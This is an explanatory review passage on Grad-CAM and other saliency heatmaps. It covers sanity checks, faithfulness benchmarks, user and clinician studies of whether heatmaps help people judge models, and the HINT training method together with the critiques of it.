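In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld offered a different defence. They argued that a handwritten digit is usually the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one might both respond to it, and a correct method would then give similar maps. They built tasks in which the right map was known and should differ between the two networks. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for a random one, so it passed. They concluded that the checks may be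 "too weak" to separate good methods from bad. They tested only plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation, so the results for Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM did not change.

The result of a sanity check depends on the network as well as the task. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, found that it depended more on the detector than on the saliency method. Guided Backpropagation drops negative gradients at ReLU steps, but one of their detectors has no ReLU steps, so the method behaves like plain gradients there. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concluded more generally that a failed check does not show that a method is insensitive to weights in every setting. A failure is still a good reason not to use the method to debug the network on which it failed.

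Passing the test doesn't prove that a heatmap is faithful, because sensitivity to the weights is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. For example, a program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and print the numbers as a heatmap. The map would change completely whenever the weights changed, so it would pass the test without explaining anything about the network.

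### Highlighting what the network cannot see

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that could not use the bottom of an image and checked whether Grad-CAM would highlight that part anyway.

They modified VGG-16 by fixing at zero all the weights leading from the lowest nine of the 14 rows in its last feature maps. Filters in the upper rows still take in pixels from lower in the image, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, had no influence on the output. The network remained realistic, and its top prediction was correct for 66.5% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the zeroed weights.

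Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 images, each image showing two animals of the same kind, with one in the invisible strip. A faithful heatmap would be dark in the strip, but Grad-CAM often highlighted the animal there. They scored each heatmap by taking the root of its summed squares in the strip and dividing it by the same measure for the whole image. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on one set and 21.6% on the other. An evenly bright map would score about 49%, so Grad-CAM favoured the visible part but still put a good deal of its signal in the strip, which could not affect the network's answer.

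This happens because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, which it applies even where the network does not use that map. Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied a simple untrained network with more than 20 filters, in which the lower half of each feature map is cut off. They proved that the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not blank, even in the half the network does not use.

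HiResCAM, which weights each cell separately, scored exactly zero in the strip. But its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, and the network could use pixels in more than half of that area.

Grad-CAM's tendency to spread importance across a whole map can also look like an advantage. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network deliberately trained with a shortcut, a marker that revealed the answer. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the marker in 100% of marked images, and on the same empty spot in 92% of clean ones. For a plain gradient map, the figures were 96% and 56%. The textbook calls Grad-CAM the more trustworthy detector because it exposed the shortcut even without the marker. Grad-CAM may have done this in the clean images, since the marker's absence could have affected the network's answer. But the invisible strip shows that Grad-CAM can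 also highlight a place that has no effect. Distinguishing the two explanations would require changing the pixels at that spot.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Researchers still have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures that are not equivalent, including how far a prediction falls when the top-ranked features are removed. Recent comparisons often rank Grad-CAM highly, but its rank depends on the network and the test.

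*Does Explainability Transfer?*, by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (August 2026), compared 13 methods on eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the box around the object 98% of the time. A random point did so 61% of the time, because the boxes are large and usually central. The team also used the objects' exact outlines, and found that only 58% of the heatmap's total brightness lay inside them. A uniform heatmap would have 18% there, so Grad-CAM did locate the objects, but much less precisely than one might infer from the 98% figure.

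Grad-CAM did worst on EfficientViT, a vision transformer that mixes information from the whole image using a form of attention that needs less computation. On the larger of two versions, its brightest point fell inside the box 55% of the time, less often than a random point. Nishankar and colleagues found that the final features of these models were unusually even across the image, which gives Grad-CAM little basis for picking out one region over another. They also measured how well each method's ratings matched the effect of altering pixels, but the methods scored about the same. They used 20 alterations per image instead of the standard 100, so a fuller test might show clearer differences.

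Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested faithfulness more directly, on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They hid each scan's patches in the order a heatmap ranked them and tracked the model's confidence. If the heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, which gives a low score. They hid patches by filling them with a fixed brightness or by masking attention, which removes a patch from the computation.

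| How patches were hidden | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When patches are covered in black, Grad-CAM's ranking of them seems hardly better than a random order. The black was darker than anything in the scans and probably disrupted the model wherever it appeared. Attention masking avoids this problem, and with it Grad-CAM did clearly better than a random order, tying for the best score with a method designed for transformers. Poolpol and colleagues also restored patches to an empty scan, starting with the most important, and Grad-CAM again did best.

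Grad-CAM beat HiResCAM in every row, although HiResCAM did better on the invisible strip. These results are compatible because HiResCAM's proof of correctness does not cover this transformer, and averaging the gradients may remove noise that would otherwise disturb the ranking of patches. Grad-CAM's map of a malignant tumour looked more diffuse than those of the other methods, so looking sharper did not make a map more faithful here.

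The model was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a map should be faithful even to a poor model, but they do not know whether the ranking would hold for a stronger model.

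## Whether heatmaps help people judge and correct a model

A heatmap can be faithful to the model and still be useless to the person looking at it. In 2017 Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies to test whether people could read their visualisations and use them to recognise the better of two networks. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Both studies used the networks VGG-16 and AlexNet, which the researchers had trained further on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs.

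### Two studies with online workers

To test whether the visualizations were class-discriminative, the researchers chose photographs with exactly two kinds of labelled object and made a separate visualization for each kind. They asked 43 workers which of the two objects each visualization depicted, and collected nine answers per visualization. Workers answered correctly 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation.

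Guessing between two options gives a score of 50% on average. Guided Backpropagation draws nearly the same picture for either object, so a score near chance is expected. Guided Grad-CAM's score is modestly above chance. A group that recognised the object in 22% of cases and guessed in the rest would score the same.

In the study of trust, 54 workers compared VGG-16 with AlexNet. They saw one picture from each network, along with the object both networks had named. They then rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, where +1 meant VGG-16 seemed slightly more reliable and +2 meant it seemed clearly more reliable. VGG-16 is the better network, scoring 79.09 on the PASCAL classification task against AlexNet's 69.20. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

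Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that their pictures can help users trust the network that generalises better. But workers favoured VGG-16 by one point with Guided Backpropagation alone, and adding Grad-CAM raised that preference by only 0.27 of a point.

The baseline score is a reason for doubt because Guided Backpropagation later failed the sanity checks. The workers may have been responding to the networks' design instead of their learned weights. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move across the image four pixels at a time, while VGG-16's are three pixels wide and move one pixel at a time. The two networks' pictures could therefore look different whatever the networks had learned, and a worker who preferred the sharper picture might have picked the better network by luck. Pictures from untrained copies of both networks would have shown how much of the preference came from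 their design.

Guided Grad-CAM failed the same checks, and neither study included the plain Grad-CAM heatmap, which passed.

The workers also saw only cases in which both networks were right. This kept the accuracy of the answers from influencing the ratings, but the study could not measure appropriate trust because the workers never saw a wrong answer.

The researchers made Guided Grad-CAM pictures for photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified, and found that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". Such pictures help someone who knows the answer is wrong and wants to know why, but making a mistake look reasonable could harm a user who doesn't know it is a mistake.

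### Doctors and nurses

The best evidence in the 2017 paper that heatmaps help people correct a model is a case study rather than a user study. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on the top 250 image search results for each word. The network did well on other images from the search engine but got only 82% right on the test images. It mistook several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors.

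Grad-CAM's heatmaps for a network that classified people as doctors or nurses highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then found that 78% of the training images of doctors showed men and 93% of those of nurses showed women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set. In the published examples, the new network's heatmaps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

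This is better evidence than a plausible picture, because the researchers acted on what they saw and the network improved. The heatmap suggested a problem, and they confirmed it by counting the images.

The researchers could have found the same lead without the heatmaps, since anyone who sorted the errors by gender would have seen the pattern. A bright patch over a face could equally reflect age, expression or a surgical mask, so the researchers had to supply the idea of gender themselves, and a gender stereotype about doctors and nurses is easy to think of. The network had also learned more than gender, because a network that went by gender alone would get only half the images right on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job.

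To measure how often heatmaps reveal a bias that nobody suspects, researchers would have to plant biases in several networks, give only some investigators the heatmaps, and count the biases they found and the false alarms. Some biases would be hard to find with heatmaps. If the doctor images had come from better cameras, for example, the clue would have been spread over the whole picture.

### Heatmaps in medicine

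Radiologists can mark where on a scan the evidence for a diagnosis lies, so researchers can compare a heatmap with those marks. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) did this for seven saliency methods and ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark.

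Grad-CAM generally located the findings better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. On average, Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference outlines was 24% lower than theirs, and its brightest point fell inside an outline 29% less often. The gap was widest for small findings and complicated shapes. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76% lower.

The network was excellent at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, but Grad-CAM's brightest point landed on the device only about 36% of the time. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may have blurred thin tubes, or the network may have relied on something else that tends to accompany them. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the network or the saliency method caused the poor localization, and a doctor who sees a heatmap in the wrong place can't tell either.

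In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations of AI predictions improve clinicians' decisions. They gave clinicians nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations were image-based, and some of the models were deliberately biased.

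Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline when they saw an ordinary model's predictions and explanations. Part of that gain came from the predictions, so the explanations must have contributed less than 4.4 points. With a biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not restore it.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on low bone density in patients over 80, which is irrelevant to these diagnoses. The explanations showed the clinicians this flaw, but their accuracy still did not recover. The doctor and nurse case went better, probably because the people reading the heatmaps had built the network. They could look at many errors together, count the training images and retrain the network, none of which a clinician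 with one patient and one heatmap can do.

Later studies of clinicians have mostly been small. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 of them and found a median of 10 clinicians per study. They rated the risk of bias as high in 31 studies and low in only eight. Grad-CAM was the most common method, used in 20 studies. The table gives their count of results for all kinds of explanation, from studies that measured each outcome directly.

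| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Safety here means whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Safety has the worst results and the fewest studies. In one of the six studies, clinicians accepted 86% of the wrong predictions that the researchers had deliberately selected.

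The review counts higher trust as a positive result, which is questionable. In a study of prostate scans, radiologists trusted the AI less after seeing heatmaps that located lesions poorly, and the review counts this as a negative result. Their lower trust may have been the right response by Batra's standard of appropriate trust.

The better studies suggest that a heatmap adds little once a clinician has the prediction. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second gain was not statistically significant. The reading order is unlikely to explain why the map added so little, because it came last and would have benefited from any improvement due to rereading the scans. In another study, researchers put an AI system with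 Grad-CAM heatmaps into live use in an emergency department. The model was accurate, but the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much more favourable result for Grad-CAM. Three radiologists read 912 images without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about 25% less time. But they always read the scans without heatmaps first, so familiarity with the scans could account for some of both gains. There was also no round in which they saw only the network's prediction, so the heatmap's own contribution is unknown.

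### From static to interactive explanations

Batra's DARPA project, EQUAS (Explainable QUestion Answering System), also found that heatmaps helped less than its members had hoped. *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021) reviews three and a half years of the project's work. The team began by showing people saliency maps, English sentences and lists of features alongside the system's answers. These static explanations had a "limited but mostly positive effect". They helped people estimate how competent a system was, but only slightly helped them predict whether it would get a particular question right.

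Batra had said that when AI outperforms humans, the purpose of its explanations is to teach people. One experiment tested whether explanations can do this. Participants learned to tell similar bird species apart and then identified new birds from memory. When they chose wrongly during training, some saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and others saw a counterfactual explanation. The counterfactual explanation marked a small region in a photograph of the bird and another in a photograph of a species it might be confused with. Copying the second region over the first would push the network towards classifying the bird as the other species.

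Participants scored 71.09% on the test after training without explanations, 74.29% with Grad-CAM and 78.77% with counterfactual explanations. Grad-CAM improved scores by less than half as much as counterfactual explanations did. A heatmap marks the part of the bird that mattered to the network, but a counterfactual also shows how that part differs in the other species, which is what a learner needs to remember.

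The team also tried explaining a whole VQA system with a few handwritten rules that people could read in under a minute. One rule was that the system is almost always wrong when a question requires reading letters or numbers. About 200 people predicted whether the system would answer correctly with the rules, and about 200 did so without them. The rules raised accuracy slightly, from 61.4% to 63.9%.

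Ferguson and colleagues then turned to explanations that people could edit or act on, partly because of other teams' results. In the preprint of *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium*, they wrote that many other teams in the DARPA programme "were getting better results when users interacted with explanations".

Their own results with interaction were mixed. In one test, a navigation program had to follow written directions through a building, and people chose the best of its five top-ranked routes. A score for how closely the route followed the directions rose from 60.2% to 69.0%. The routes showed people what the program might do, but not why it ranked one above another. In another test, people tried to improve an image detector by picking one of five features for it to count as evidence against a match. They picked a helpful one 38% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice,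 but their wrong picks hurt the detector so much that the average improvement was close to zero.

The team proposed more broadly that people should be able to correct a system by editing its explanation. This works only if the edit changes the system's computation. A Grad-CAM heatmap is only an output, so painting over the bright patch leaves the network unchanged.

### Training a network to look where people look

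Batra and several colleagues had already tried to use heatmaps to correct models. In *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019), they trained VQA and captioning networks to rely on the parts of an image that people found important. HINT stands for Human Importance-aware Network Tuning.

The human data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a blurred image and a question, and sharpened parts of the image until they could answer. These records covered about 6% of the VQA dataset. The network divided each image into boxes around likely objects. For each box $r$, the researchers added up the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the box's features, which gave the network's importance $\alpha^r$. They then looked for pairs of boxes that the network ranked in the opposite order from people, and trained it to reduce

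$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(r',r)\in\mathcal{S}} \left|\alpha^{r'} - \alpha^{r}\right| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of misordered pairs, $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between that penalty and the one for misordered pairs. Suppose people relied on the bananas and ignored the market stall behind them, while the network gave the bananas an importance of 0.1 and the stall 0.5. That pair adds 0.4 to the misordering penalty. Training can reduce it by making the answer depend more on the bananas or less on the stall.

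Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, a version of the VQA dataset in which the common answers differ between training and test. "Tennis" might be the usual answer to "What sport...?" in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a network that memorised "tennis" will fail. HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.49% to 46.73%, and on the standard dataset from 62.85% to 63.38%. The rank correlation between the network's importances and people's rose from −0.09 to 0.18, which is still low.

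The researchers also asked 42 online workers to compare heatmaps from captioning networks with and without HINT. The workers found the HINT network more reasonable in 49.9% of responses and the original in 33.1%. The researchers took this as a gain in trustworthiness, but they had trained the network to match human judgements of importance, so people would be expected to prefer its heatmaps. Caption quality hardly changed, with the score rising by 0.02 on one version of the captioning data and falling by 0.02 on another.

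Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, challenged the explanation for the gains on VQA-CP. They repeated the training with the human importance scores reversed, so that the network learned to rely on the regions people had ignored, and again with random scores. If HINT worked by directing the network to the right regions, both changes should have eliminated the gains.

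| Training on VQA-CP | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| No HINT | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| HINT, human scores | 73.9% | 48.2% |
| HINT, reversed scores | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| HINT, fixed random scores | 72.0% | 48.1% |
| Penalty on every answer, no scores | 78.0% | 48.9% |

The reversed and random scores worked just as well. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra penalty merely disrupted training, which made the network less likely to give the usual answers. That helps on VQA-CP, where those answers are wrong in the test set. To check this, they dropped the importance scores and instead penalised the network for giving any answer, right or wrong, on 1% of the data. This did slightly better than HINT.

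When Shrestha and colleagues tested their HINT network on the standard dataset, where the usual answers remain useful, its accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%. The original HINT paper had reported a small gain there, but its network had also trained on ordinary examples without human data. Shrestha and colleagues also saw a small gain when they used the full training set.

Training with HINT on human scores moved the network's importances somewhat closer to people's, but this was not what raised its accuracy. Networks trained on these scores relied on relevant regions more often than those trained on reversed or random scores. Still, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 29.76% of correct answers.

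*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) defends the general approach. It argues that researchers had trained and tested these methods on many questions for which the network's input lacked the relevant visual information, so no training could have taught the network to look in the right place. The human guidance was also noisy. In GQA, another dataset of questions about images, matching objects by position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching them by meaning marked only 2.6. With cleaner data, good guidance might do better than random guidance. That would be a reason to try HINT's idea again, but it would not change what caused the original gains.
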